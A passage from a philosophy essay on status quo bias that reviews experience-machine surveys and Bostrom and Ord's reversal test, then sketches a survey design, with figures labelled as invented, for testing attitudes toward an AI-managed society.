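Weijers concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since the share of people staying out fell from 58 to 32 percent. This does not follow, because the percentages do not measure how much each person values reality. A small loss of value could change many answers if many people were nearly undecided. The added paragraph also says that everyone the participant trusts chose the machine, which might persuade her that it is a good choice. Even so, the result suggests that some of what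 looks like attachment to reality is attachment to particular people. The remaining 32 percent stayed out even though they would lose everyone close to them and have less pleasure.

Weijers also looked for personal traits associated with accepting. In the basic version, people were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed during the past week, or scored higher on closed-mindedness. He warned that this analysis was "fishing", because he had tested many traits without correcting for their number.

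### A neutral starting point

If Nozick's scenario favours reality and the reversed one favours the machine, one remedy is to give the person no single starting point. Weijers did this in the experiments behind *Nozick's experience machine is dead*. In August 2012 he surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students in four lectures. Each student read one of seven scenarios and gave a reason for their answer.

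Weijers began with Nozick's 1974 version, in which 16 percent chose the machine. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the stipulations, such as worrying that the machine would not work properly. Weijers attributed another 10 percent to overactive imagination, and 9 percent disliked the idea of coming out every two years. Even if one discards the answers in the first two groups, roughly 37 of the remaining 50 students refused.

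Weijers then rewrote the scenario in stages. In the "Self" version he removed features he considered irrelevant, and in the "Stranger" version students judged what would be best for a man called Boris. In the final version, "Stranger NSQ" ("no status quo"), Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He now has to choose one of them for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked the students to pick the best thing for Boris to do "for himself", ignoring the effects on his family and on society. About 55 percent chose the machine.

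In his workshop slides, Weijers attributes 16 points of the increase from Nozick's version to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to judging for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. These total 40 points, but the percentages from the published experiment differ by only 38. The slides are headed "2011/2014", so Weijers may have combined results from more than one experiment.

The slides also give p-values of 0.004, 0.035 and 0.025 for the three steps, but not the test used. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change in the scenario had no effect. In the article, Weijers compared scenarios using one-tailed Fisher's exact tests. In a one-tailed test, the researcher predicts the direction of the difference in advance, and the p-value is typically about half that of a two-tailed test. Weijers had a reason to expect more people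 to choose the machine at each stage, so using one-tailed tests is defensible, but it makes the borderline results look stronger.

This matters most for the last step, the only one that isolates the starting point. One comparison in the article has a p-value of 0.457, and its place in the notes suggests that it is the comparison between the Stranger scenario and the neutral start. If so, the 2012 experiment gave almost no sign that the neutral start made a difference once students were judging for someone else. Weijers had tested a similar pair of scenarios in 2011, when 75 of 124 students (60 percent) chose the machine with the neutral start, compared with 45 of 93 (48 percent) without it. The one-tailed p-value for this 12-point gap was 0.051. A p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone is at work, so it cannot also be the probability that chance was responsible. Weijers therefore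 makes a common mistake in saying that one can be about 95 percent confident that the difference was not due to chance.

The overall rise from 16 to about 55 percent is much too large to dismiss as chance, so describing the choice differently can change the majority's answer. But Weijers changed several other things too, so the rise does not show that status quo bias produced most of the original answers. Judging for a stranger could remove a bias, but people may care less about a stranger's contact with reality than about their own. The size of the neutral-start group is also uncertain. Rowland gives 82 students and Weijers's notes give 77. The lower number is probably right, because 42 out of 77 rounds to the 54.5 percent that Rowland quotes.

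### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland's main objection to the neutral start is that Boris would have a far more pleasurable life in the machine. Someone who chooses it for him might believe that reality is good in itself but that pleasure matters more. Rowland argues that many people hold this view, which he calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". He points to De Brigard's results, in which 87 percent preferred the machine to prison but only 50 percent preferred it to Monaco. We would expect these answers from people who care about both pleasure and reality, since choosing prison would mean giving up a great deal of pleasure and choosing Monaco would not.

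So Rowland made the two lives equally happy. He gave 81 people on Mechanical Turk a revised version of the Boris story, in which half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine and half in reality. The machine is safe and will not break down, and both lives will be new to him. He will die if he does not choose one, which rules out doing nothing. Seventy-three participants, or 90 percent, said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

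The survey had no option for saying that the choice made no difference, which is the answer a hedonist should give. Buscicchi thinks this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland had already replied in a footnote that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and that most explained that reality matters in itself. He adds that people who saw no difference would have ticked the two boxes about equally often. Since hardly anyone chose the machine, there cannot have been many such people.

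Rowland is right that random guessing could not have produced his result, but people who are almost indifferent may still choose reality to be safe, as in the comparison between the twins Molly and Polly. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise this "freebie problem" against all comparisons between lives that differ only by one good that requires no sacrifice.

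Weijers and Nicholls show that the same method would also count against other theories. Suppose two people satisfy exactly the same number of desires, but one feels wonderful throughout life and the other feels terrible. Even a convinced desire theorist would be wise to choose the happy life, so that choice is very weak evidence against desire theories.

The philosopher Eden Lin defends equal-happiness comparisons like the one Hawkins used for the twins, in which readers judge which of two lives is higher in welfare, not which one someone should choose. Lin argues that status quo bias cannot affect this judgment because neither person changes from one kind of life to another. Roger Crisp, whose case Hawkins adapted, is a hedonist.

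Weijers and Nicholls think that the freebie problem applies to Lin as well, because people usually choose the life they judge better. But Lin's question is less open to the problem than Rowland's, which asked for the best thing for Boris to do. A person who is 95 percent sure of hedonism should choose the real life to be safe, but if asked which life is better, she should answer that they are probably equal. If she says the real life is better, she is reporting a belief that conflicts with hedonism. Ordinary participants may not notice the difference between choosing a life and judging it better, however, so an experimenter would have to offer "equal" as an answer and check that they understood it.

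Moral judgments may also affect these comparisons. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that Crisp's real person contributes to the world, while the person in the machine contributes nothing. A reader who admires the contribution might mistake her admiration for a judgment about how well the life went for the person living it. The same worry applies to Shelly Kagan's older example of a businessman who dies happy without knowing that his family and colleagues were deceiving him. Readers may pity him because his wife wronged him as well as because he lacked something good.

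Weijers and Nicholls propose making people weigh reality against pleasure by asking them to rate two lives from 1 to 10 by how good each was for the person who lived it. One person had very positive experiences and spent his whole life in a machine without knowing it, and the other had slightly positive experiences in reality. Participants could rate the lives as equal, and by varying the gap in happiness, an experimenter could also measure how much happiness people think reality is worth.

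### A pill and a world of pure pleasure

Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine might come from its electrodes and tanks. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with less artificial and less invasive options, including an "experience pill". Buscicchi reports that 29 percent of participants accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted the pill.

A person who takes the pill feels much better but still sees the world as it is and lives among real people. Buscicchi therefore argues that the pill and the machine should not be compared, because the pill does not force a choice between pleasure and reality. It instead tests whether people want good feelings that do not fit their situation. This criticism is fair if the aim is to measure fear of machines, but the result is still useful because 47 percent refused a large increase in pleasure that would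 not have cut them off from the world. Some of the people who refuse Nozick's machine may likewise be objecting to artificial happiness rather than the loss of reality.

Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university for something closer to a judgment about a whole society. She described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant pleasure, much like the effect of heroin, with no virtual world. She asked whether this was a good future that people should want to achieve, and only 5.3 percent said yes.

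Inglis took this as evidence against hedonism. According to Buscicchi, she thought including everyone would keep moral concerns out of the answers, since nobody who needed help would be left outside. Buscicchi replies that describing a future for everyone may encourage moral judgments, and he is probably right. Someone can believe the users would have excellent lives and still think humanity should not aim at such a future. Participants may also have imagined that constant pleasure would be boring, which contradicts the description, or found the scenario disgusting. They also all lived outside the machine, so the study has the same one-sided starting point as Nozick's thought experiment.

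### Whether surveys can test the case

Smith doubted that any survey could test the experience machine, arguing that a person filling in a form cannot take on the state of mind of someone who really faces such an important decision. Buscicchi thinks this distance may be an advantage, because people are likely to judge more rationally when they are not feeling strong emotions.

Which of them is right depends on what the survey is for. If researchers want to predict how many people would enter a real machine, Smith's objection is strong. If they want people's considered judgment about which life is better, panic at the moment of decision would probably not help. Smith's objection also applies to Nozick's readers, who only imagine the choice, as survey participants do. Someone who rejects the surveys for this reason must also give up the original argument against hedonism, at least where it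 relies on what people say they would choose.

Smith also complained that De Brigard had tested only students. Buscicchi answers that the experiments were meant to challenge the way philosophers use intuitions, not to discover what people in general think. A student sample may be enough for that purpose. But the more careful version of Nozick's argument includes a claim about the vast majority of reasonable people, and surveys of a few groups of first-year students cannot establish or refute it. Weijers compares Smith's 71 percent, from a varied sample, with De Brigard's 59 percent, from students who read a similar scenario. The two figures are fairly close, which is some evidence that students are typical, but it is weak because it comes from only two surveys with different wording.

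Others reply that the judgments of untrained people should not count for much. According to this "expertise defence", philosophers have years of practice with thought experiments and know how to set irrelevant details aside. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by presenting several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople. Buscicchi reports that the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions than the laypeople's. Among those who preferred reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople gave answers that showed some failure to imagine the case as described. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the thought experiment includes an instruction to set such duties aside.

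Löhr's results weaken the case for replacing the surveys with expert opinion. They do not show that philosophical training is useless, because the philosophers were slightly more consistent, and constructing good arguments is a different skill from reacting to a story about a machine. Buscicchi adds that philosophers may be biased, since many of them learned from textbooks that nobody should enter the machine.

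### What the results mean for hedonism

Choosing the machine in these experiments doesn't show that someone accepts hedonism. If status quo bias makes the refusals in Nozick's version unreliable, it also makes the decisions to stay in De Brigard's machine unreliable. The 87 percent who preferred the machine to prison don't provide evidence for hedonism either, because nearly every theory of well-being allows that a prisoner's life could be worse than a pleasant illusion.

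Weijers's neutral start is the best case for the hedonist, since most of the students chose the machine and the question was about Boris's own good. But hedonism implies that the machine is much better for Boris, because nearly all his happiest experiences took place there, yet about 45 percent of the students said he should choose reality. Some of them may have misunderstood the case, but others may have meant what they said. The majority who chose the machine could have held Rowland's pleasure-weighted view, which is not hedonism.

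Weijers concluded that the neutral-start scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being. He and Nicholls later proposed a rule less favourable to hedonism for their rating experiment, writing that it would be reasonable to consider hedonism false unless the vast majority of acceptable answers rated the happier machine life as better. By that standard, a 55 percent majority for the machine would count against hedonism. The standard is too strict, because a nearly even split could come from confusion or from weak preferences on both sides.

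Nozick's argument relies on a large and stable majority preferring reality. It loses much of its force because the majority in these experiments depends heavily on whether people start in the machine or in reality, whom they would lose, and how much happier the machine would make them. A hedonist who wanted to use the experiments as positive evidence would need a similarly stable majority for the happier life, and no version that made people choose between pleasure and reality on fair terms has found one.

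## The reversal test as an argument

De Brigard and Weijers changed the starting point of the choice, so that the person was already in the machine or had spent half a life there. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) keep the starting point and ask whether raising or lowering some quantity would be good. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think a safe and affordable way of making everyone more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether a safe way of making everyone less intelligent would have good ones.

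In a reversed scenario about intelligence, participants would instead imagine that they already belonged to a more intelligent population and could drop to today's level. That design compares the same two states from opposite starting points. The reversal test compares three states (less, the present amount, and more) and needs no experiment. Anyone who rejects both a decrease and an increase has to explain why the present amount is best.

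### Why the present value would be a coincidence

Most people who think higher intelligence would make things worse think lower intelligence would too. Together these judgments imply that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

The argument can be illustrated with a graph of how the overall value of the consequences varies with average intelligence. If the curve slopes upward at the present level, a small increase in intelligence would improve matters, and if it slopes downward, a small decrease would. Both changes make things worse only if the present level is at a peak, or local optimum. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the burden of proof falls on those who reject both changes. If they cannot explain why the present level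 is a local optimum, there is reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

The reversal test can justify only a suspicion of status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) describes the test as a fallible guide, since failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the bias. Someone who fails it may have a good reason that she cannot put into words, particularly when her judgment is an intuition.

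The test also applies only to quantities that vary continuously, and Bostrom and Ord use it only on judgments about consequences, leaving open whether some changes are wrong for other reasons. Some opponents of change pass the test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children. He rejects a change in only one direction, so he does not have to defend the present level of influence. The United States President's Council on Bioethics, however, doubted that much longer lives would be good, said it would not favour shorter ones, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that it owed its readers an argument.

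### Evidence for the bias

The coincidence is more suspicious because people generally tend to favour whatever they have. As evidence of this tendency, Bostrom and Ord cite the studies of mugs and electricity customers described earlier, though they concede that students who kept their mugs may have grown fond of them. Fondness is a less likely explanation of their third example, from a 1988 article by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. Participants imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read that much of the money was already in one of these investments, and that the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. Participants were much more likely to choose an investment when much of the money was already in it.

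One probable cause is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that would kill 600 people. In one version, 72 percent of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to a gamble. Only 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. Most social changes bring both gains and losses, so a person who overweights the losses will reject some changes that are improvements.

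After preregistering their hypotheses, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with 311 American participants, then another 316. The first group answered only two of the scenarios. The effect was strongest when participants divided a road-safety budget between cars and highways. The odds of choosing a given division were at least 2.47 times as high when it was the current one as when another division was. They also found good support for the bias in choices between college jobs and between investments, but little or none in choices of colour for a new car, where the original study had found it for every colour.

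Changing the colour would cost nothing, the buyer would know exactly what she was getting, and most people know which colours they like. In the other scenarios, participants could suspect hidden costs or risks. They may also have assumed that somebody had good reasons for the current road-safety budget. Xiao and colleagues could not test these explanations, but if the explanations are right, some of what looks like bias is a reasonable response to missing information. The replications therefore give stronger support to the claim that people tend to keep the current option than to the claim that they are wrong to do so.

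Their experiments also involved only imagined starting points. A study of car insurance in two American states examined actual choices. In Pennsylvania, 75 percent of drivers kept a full right to sue when they could have given it up for a lower premium. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra to get that right, only 20 percent bought it.

### Four ways to meet the challenge

Bostrom and Ord consider four replies that someone who opposes raising human intelligence could make. The first is that evolution has already found the best value for the trait. This is plausible for the ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have removed ratios that worked badly. It is much less plausible for intelligence. Numeracy matters far more now than it did on the savanna, while the drawbacks of a large brain, such as its need for food and the risk of a difficult birth, matter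 less. Evolution may also have missed useful traits that require several mutations at once. Selection favours traits that help people pass on their genes, whether or not those traits improve their lives.

A second reply appeals to transition costs. An American could think the metric system is better than the customary one but oppose switching because of the expense. Bostrom and Ord answer that the transition costs of raising intelligence would occur once, while the benefits would be permanent, and that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. They admit that nobody could add up all the costs and benefits, so people would have to rely partly on intuition, which status quo bias could again affect.

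The third reply appeals to risk. If the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, it may be wise to leave things alone even if the present value is probably not the best. Bostrom and Ord object that uncertainty alone favours neither side, since the results could also be better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. The example shows that people can underestimate the benefits of a change, but not how often they do, because Bostrom and Ord picked a change they already considered a success.

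The last reply comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we decide. On this view, there may be no moral reason to create more intelligent people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord answer that people alive now could benefit from a cleverer younger generation, which might find more cures and look after them better in old age. As for enhancing adults, hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become less intelligent, so those who think a small increase in intelligence would also be bad for them have to explain why. Bostrom and Ord accept that a very large increase might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. They compare this to growing up, which nobody regards as bad for children. But an adult has projects and relationships that a small child has not yet formed, so she may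 have more to lose.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second test in response to the transition costs and the person-affecting reply. Suppose a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should use it. Many years later the chemical begins to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before the contamination unless they prevent it. They could keep their intelligence where it is by pouring poison into the water or having brain surgery.

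Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to do either. But if people do neither, they will end up in the same state as if they had used the therapy without any accident. Bostrom and Ord argue that if this state is good enough to accept after the accident, there is a strong case for bringing it about directly. The story separates two meanings of "status quo". At first, people preserve it by acting to keep their intelligence at its usual level, while later they preserve it by letting events take their course.

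Bostrom and Ord call this test especially useful against arguments based on transition costs and person-affecting ethics, and claim that it takes all four replies into account. They are right about the first two. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer pupils as the chemical disappeared, and the same people would become more intelligent, so both considerations apply equally in either case. The evolutionary reply also fails, because someone who believed that the old level was best should want to preserve it. The test only partly answers the argument from risk. A more intelligent population might be dangerous in either case, but by the time the chemical disappears, people have used the therapy for years and know its side effects. Bostrom and Ord can ignore this difference because they stipulate that the therapy is safe, which a real proposal would not guarantee.

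The judgment about the end of the story may itself be biased. People often judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Someone might reject the original enhancement and later accept the rise in intelligence, both because she dislikes intervening. Her judgments would then be inconsistent, but that alone would not show which one is mistaken. She might also accept the rise because preventing it would mean poisoning a water supply, which is horrible whatever its effect on average intelligence.

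A daily pill would make the comparison fairer. When the chemical disappeared, people could return to their old level by stopping the pill, and nobody would have to poison anyone. If they preferred to keep taking it, horror at poisoning could not explain their preference, though habit might. Bostrom and Ord mention a similar case in which people take growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height. If the cause of the fall disappeared, they might sensibly stop taking the hormone, because clothes and buildings suit their present height and being taller would bring no obvious benefit.

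### Why large changes weaken the test

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test tends to give a less definite result when the proposed change is very large. Their reason is that a local optimum is less surprising in a wide range of values than in a narrow one.

Suppose, for example, that a quantity runs from 0 to 100 and now stands at 50. Its value to society peaks at a single level, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and falls evenly on both sides. Moving from 50 to 52 makes things worse if the peak is below 51, the halfway point. Moving to 48 makes things worse if the peak is above 49. Both changes are therefore bad only if the peak lies between 49 and 51.

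| Size of the change | Both directions are worse if the peak lies between | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 and 51 | 2% |
| 10 | 45 and 55 | 10% |
| 50 | 25 and 75 | 50% |

Someone who rejects both small changes is making a claim that has only a 2 percent chance of being true before she gives any reason for it. Someone who rejects both changes of 50, to 0 or 100, has no coincidence to explain, because the claim that both would be bad has a 50 percent chance of being true. She also need not think that the present value is best. If the peak is at 60, she can recommend a move from 50 to 60 and still reject 0 and 100, since both are much further from the peak than 50 is.

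These percentages depend on the shape of the curve, and the curve for a real society might have several peaks. A distant peak could be higher than the nearest one, so a society that no small reform could improve might still be much worse than a very different society. The reversal test therefore gives little reason to accuse people of bias when they reject a radically different future, but passing the test for small changes does not show that they are right to reject it.

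A defender of the test could try to divide a large change into small ones. Bostrom and Ord suggest something similar in another footnote, imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a later rise in intelligence. People end up far more intelligent than today, and Bostrom and Ord ask at which step anyone should have objected. But judgments about the later steps concern populations that nobody has ever belonged to, so they may be no more reliable than a judgment about the whole change. On the simple curve, the steps also stop being improvements after the peak, and accepting the early steps does not reveal where the peak is.

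Judgments about small steps can also conflict with a judgment about the whole change. Nebel describes an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin that begins with a very long life containing two years of excruciating torture. This seems better than an equally long life with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of still milder torture. More such steps lead to a life whose only extra suffering is one more mosquito bite a month. Each step seems to make the life worse, yet the last life seems better than the first. Temkin takes seriously the possibility that each life could be better than the next without the first being better than the last. Anyone who rejects that possibility must accept that at least one of these intuitive comparisons is wrong.

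Bostrom and Ord remark that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about altering human beings, perhaps because people have more experience of economic change and are therefore less biased about it. If so, status quo bias is probably strongest for unfamiliar changes, such as a move to a radically different society. But the test would be least decisive for such societies, because they are so far from present conditions.

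### Cohen's defence of existing things

The reversal test treats the present state as one point on a scale, with no special reason to keep it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) disagrees in *Rescuing conservatism*, where he defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when people could replace it with something more valuable. In his view, a person can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it, and can also value it for its special relation to her. He adds more briefly that people must accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything.

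Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten children and twice as many animals as before. The new children do not make up for the loss of the first, and it would be strange for Job to think they did. Cohen's principle extends a similar attitude to works of art, cultures and institutions. On this view, a person who would happily exchange the University of Oxford for a slightly better university overlooks a reason to keep the existing one.

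Nebel uses the principle to answer the reversal test. An opponent of changing human intelligence can say that both an increase and a decrease would damage existing ways of life. It is then no coincidence that the present level is better than those just above and below it, because people would have formed valuable ways of life around whatever level they had. On the graph, conservatism adds a small peak at the present value, wherever that is. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence could still outweigh the reason to keep things as they are.

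The principle applies only to things that are valuable. In one of Nebel's examples, a genie offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road. It will reverse the signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on the right, so the change will cause no disruption. Many people would say Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the present rule. The principle also gives no reason to preserve injustice or suffering, and Nebel thinks ending them usually matters more than keeping existing valuable things.

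Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, suspect that Cohen's view is an instance of status quo bias. Cohen had tried to avoid this charge by pointing out that Bostrom and Ord discuss only the value of consequences, whereas he was discussing how people should treat valuable things. Nebel does not think this is enough, since an outcome may be better partly because people in it did what they had reason to do. He accepts that conservatism supports status quo bias and concludes that the bias is sometimes rational. The dispute is partly about words, since Bostrom and Ord define the bias as irrational and Nebel does not, but the substantive question is whether Cohen's principle is true.

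*Against Conservatism About Value* argues that Cohen's principle turns a known irrational tendency into a theory. People who overvalue what they already have would find the principle attractive even if it were false. This weakens its intuitive support but doesn't refute the principle. The objection has less force against the example of Job, because a father who refuses to treat his children as replaceable is not making a mistake. But Job's love is personal, so his example doesn't show that a stranger has a reason to prefer existing things to better ones.

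Many of Cohen's examples may not need a special principle. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), someone who wants to maximize value can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. An old cathedral has a history that a finer new one lacks, so replacing it may not be an improvement. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it, and that this explanation avoids status quo bias. On either account, a defender of the status quo has to say why the things she wants to keep are valuable, which is close to what Bostrom and Ord demand.

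Under Cohen's principle, a conservative may prefer x if x exists and y does not, but she might have preferred y if y had existed instead. Nebel argues that this need not be inconsistent, because she would hold the two preferences from different starting points. So a rational conservative could refuse to enter Nozick's machine and also refuse to leave it, at least if life inside contained something worth preserving. As with Kawall's imagined refusers, neither refusal would show which life was better. Similarly, the wish of people today to keep their own society does not show that it is better than the alternatives.

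### Caution under uncertainty

Favouring the status quo can be reasonable even if existing things have no special claim to be preserved. Nebel, for example, has only ever owned Apple computers. Another brand might suit him better, but he is more than satisfied and prefers the safe option. He also cycles the same route to each place he goes, because working out the best one every time would take more effort than it saved. Xiao and colleagues mention similar explanations, including that an option that has worked so far will probably keep working.

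Suppose, with invented figures, that the present arrangement is worth 50, and that a proposed change has an 80 percent chance of producing something worth 60 and a 20 percent chance of producing something worth nothing. The change has an expected value of 48, so an unbiased person could refuse it even though it would probably be an improvement. If the chance of success rose to 90 percent, the expected value would be 54, and she would need another reason to refuse. Bostrom and Ord would accept this reasoning. They object to people who cite uncertainty without comparing the possible gains with the possible losses.

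Uncertainty also cannot easily explain all the experimental results. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave participants no more information about the current option than about the others, but participants still favoured the current one. Xiao and colleagues reply that people may have assumed they knew more about the current option, as someone who already works at a college would know her colleagues. Their explanation is plausible for the job scenario, but less so for investments in an imaginary inheritance.

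*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends the bias more broadly, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. The difficulties that Bostrom and Ord raised about evolution apply here. An inclination that helped people survive in the past may work badly in a new environment, and may never have made them happier. It could still be a sensible default for someone who has to decide quickly and knows little about the alternatives.

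All these reasons for caution concern what to choose when the results are uncertain, so they do not apply to a thought experiment that stipulates the results.

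## How a reversed test of an AI-managed society would work

There appears to be no published experiment in which some participants decide whether to enter an AI-managed society and others decide whether to leave one, so the vignettes below are illustrations and their percentages are invented.

### The nearest existing experiment

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, reversed the starting point for two much narrower decisions. In one study, 594 Americans read about a college that screened applicants with either human admissions officers or an algorithm. The college had used its method for ten years, most other colleges used it too, and the admissions system depended on it. Participants then learned that one of the two methods, when tested on 100 old applications, had missed 16 of the 30 students who later failed to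 graduate, and they recommended officers or algorithms for the future. A second study, with 605 people, was about checking loudspeakers for faults.

Tariq and colleagues report how many participants recommended the method that had erred. Since there were only two options, their figures also give the share who recommended the algorithm:

| Task, and which method erred | Humans are the usual method | Algorithm is the usual method |
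|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans erred | 45% | 82% |
| Admissions, algorithm erred | 11% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, humans erred | 52% | 93% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm erred | 6% | 31% |

The algorithm did better in every row when it was the usual method, so some of the resistance to it probably came from its being new. But Tariq and colleagues accept that preferring the usual method could be rational. Ten years of use suggests that a method works, and replacing something a system depends on is expensive. Some aversion to the algorithm also remained when it was the usual method. Participants still judged its mistakes more harshly than identical human ones, although the gap in the admissions study shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 points on a six-point scale.

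These results are a weak guide to AI rule because the college could drop its algorithm after a bad test, whereas nobody in the AI-managed society can remove the AI managers, which are assumed to decide well.

### Three vignettes

In a test of AI rule, every participant could begin with the same description:

> Arden and Brill are neighbouring countries that are equally rich and share a language. In Brill, elected officials and their staff match people to jobs, homes and medical treatments. In Arden, AI systems do this, and nobody can overrule them or take the work back. People in both countries may turn down any job, home or treatment. The AI systems work well and will not break down. People in Arden live about three years longer and are a little happier, and the same will be true of anyone who moves there.

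Each participant would then read one of three endings, chosen at random. The first is about entering an AI-managed society:

> You have always lived in Brill. You now have one chance to move to Arden. Your family and close friends will live wherever you do, and you will have similar work. You cannot change your mind later. Which country would be better for you?

The next is about leaving one:

> You have always lived in Arden. You now have one chance to move to Brill. Your family and close friends will live wherever you do, and you will have similar work. You cannot change your mind later. Which country would be better for you?

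The last has no single starting point:

> Maria has lived half her life in Arden and half in Brill, moving every year. She must now settle in one of them. Her family and close friends will live wherever she does, and she will have similar work in either country. She cannot change her mind later. Which country would be better for Maria?

The difference in welfare is the same in all three endings, and anyone who chooses Brill gives up three years of life. Family and friends come along because people in the experience machine studies may have stayed in the machine to avoid losing them. Neither choice can be reversed, because a right to return would weaken the managers' power over the people who moved. Maria has to pick a country, as Boris did in Rowland's version of his story, so she cannot end up in either by doing nothing.

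After choosing, participants would rate each life from 1 to 10, so those who see no difference could give equal ratings. They would also say which country is more just, since someone could think that Arden would be better for her but that nobody should have to live under its managers. Researchers could check comprehension by asking whether anyone in Arden can overrule the AI systems. In the admissions study, participants who failed comprehension questions had to reread the information and answer correctly before continuing.

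In Maria's ending, participants judge for a stranger and from a neutral start, and either change could affect their answers. Two more groups could read the entering and leaving endings with Maria in place of "you". If their answers matched those of the groups that read "you", judging for a stranger would probably not matter much.

### Separating the lean from the pull

Suppose 25 percent of participants who start in Brill would enter Arden, and 65 percent of those who start in Arden would stay. In a simple model, a share L of people would choose Arden if they had no starting point, and the pull of the status quo shifts p percentage points of them towards the country where they start. Then L − p = 25 and L + p = 65, so L = (25 + 65)/2 = 45 percent and p = (65 − 25)/2 = 20 points. A researcher who ran only the entering version would report a three-to-one majority against AI rule, while the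 model implies a narrow majority of 55 to 45.

Of every 100 people, 25 would choose Arden and 35 would choose Brill wherever they started, and 40 would stay where they were. This assumes that nobody would leave Arden if she started there and also leave Brill if she started there. The model's lean of 45 percent further assumes that the 40 would split evenly if they had no starting point, but the two reversed versions give no evidence of this and are compatible with any lean from 25 to 65 percent.

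Maria's ending tests that assumption. If about 45 percent chose Arden for her, the even split would look right. If 60 percent did, starting in Brill would lower support for Arden by 35 points, while starting in Arden would raise it by only 5. A result of 80 percent would be outside the possible range, so something besides the starting point must have changed. The published experience machine results have this problem, because the share who chose the machine for Boris was larger than the share who plugged in and larger than the share who stayed in when told nothing about their real life.

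An experiment on gambling shows why a neutral version is useful. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), participants chose between lotteries, two of which had the same average payoff but different risks. With no default, about two thirds chose the safer lottery. When the riskier one was the default, about two thirds kept it, even though the experimenters had added a third lottery meant to make the safer one look more attractive. Someone who saw only the second result might have concluded that the participants liked risk. Most of those who kept the default had apparently thought about swapping, so inattention alone doesn't explain their choice.

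The model also treats the pull as a fixed number of points, but in the admissions study it varied. Making the algorithm the usual method raised support for it by 37 points when the officers had erred, but by only 9 when the algorithm had. A pull of 20 points would therefore apply only to Arden as described, and the pull could be quite different if residents lived ten years longer.

### How many people the test needs

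An experiment with small groups can miss a large effect. If two groups are the same size and their answers are near 50 percent, each group needs about 3.9/d² people, where d is the difference to be detected, written as a proportion. The 3.9 assumes two conventional standards: a 5 percent two-sided test, which has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size d. These standards correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 is about 3.9.

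| People in each group | Smallest difference the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 24 | 40 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 270 | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |

Detecting a difference of 12 points, about what Weijers found when he introduced a neutral start, requires about 270 people per group. With 24 per group, as in De Brigard's study, an experimenter would usually miss it.

Groups of 24 are large enough to detect the invented gap between 25 and 65 percent. Checking the even split requires larger groups, because the midpoint of the other two results is itself an estimate. Detecting that Maria's result lies 12 points from that midpoint takes about 190 people in each of the three groups.

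### Applying the reversal test to delegation

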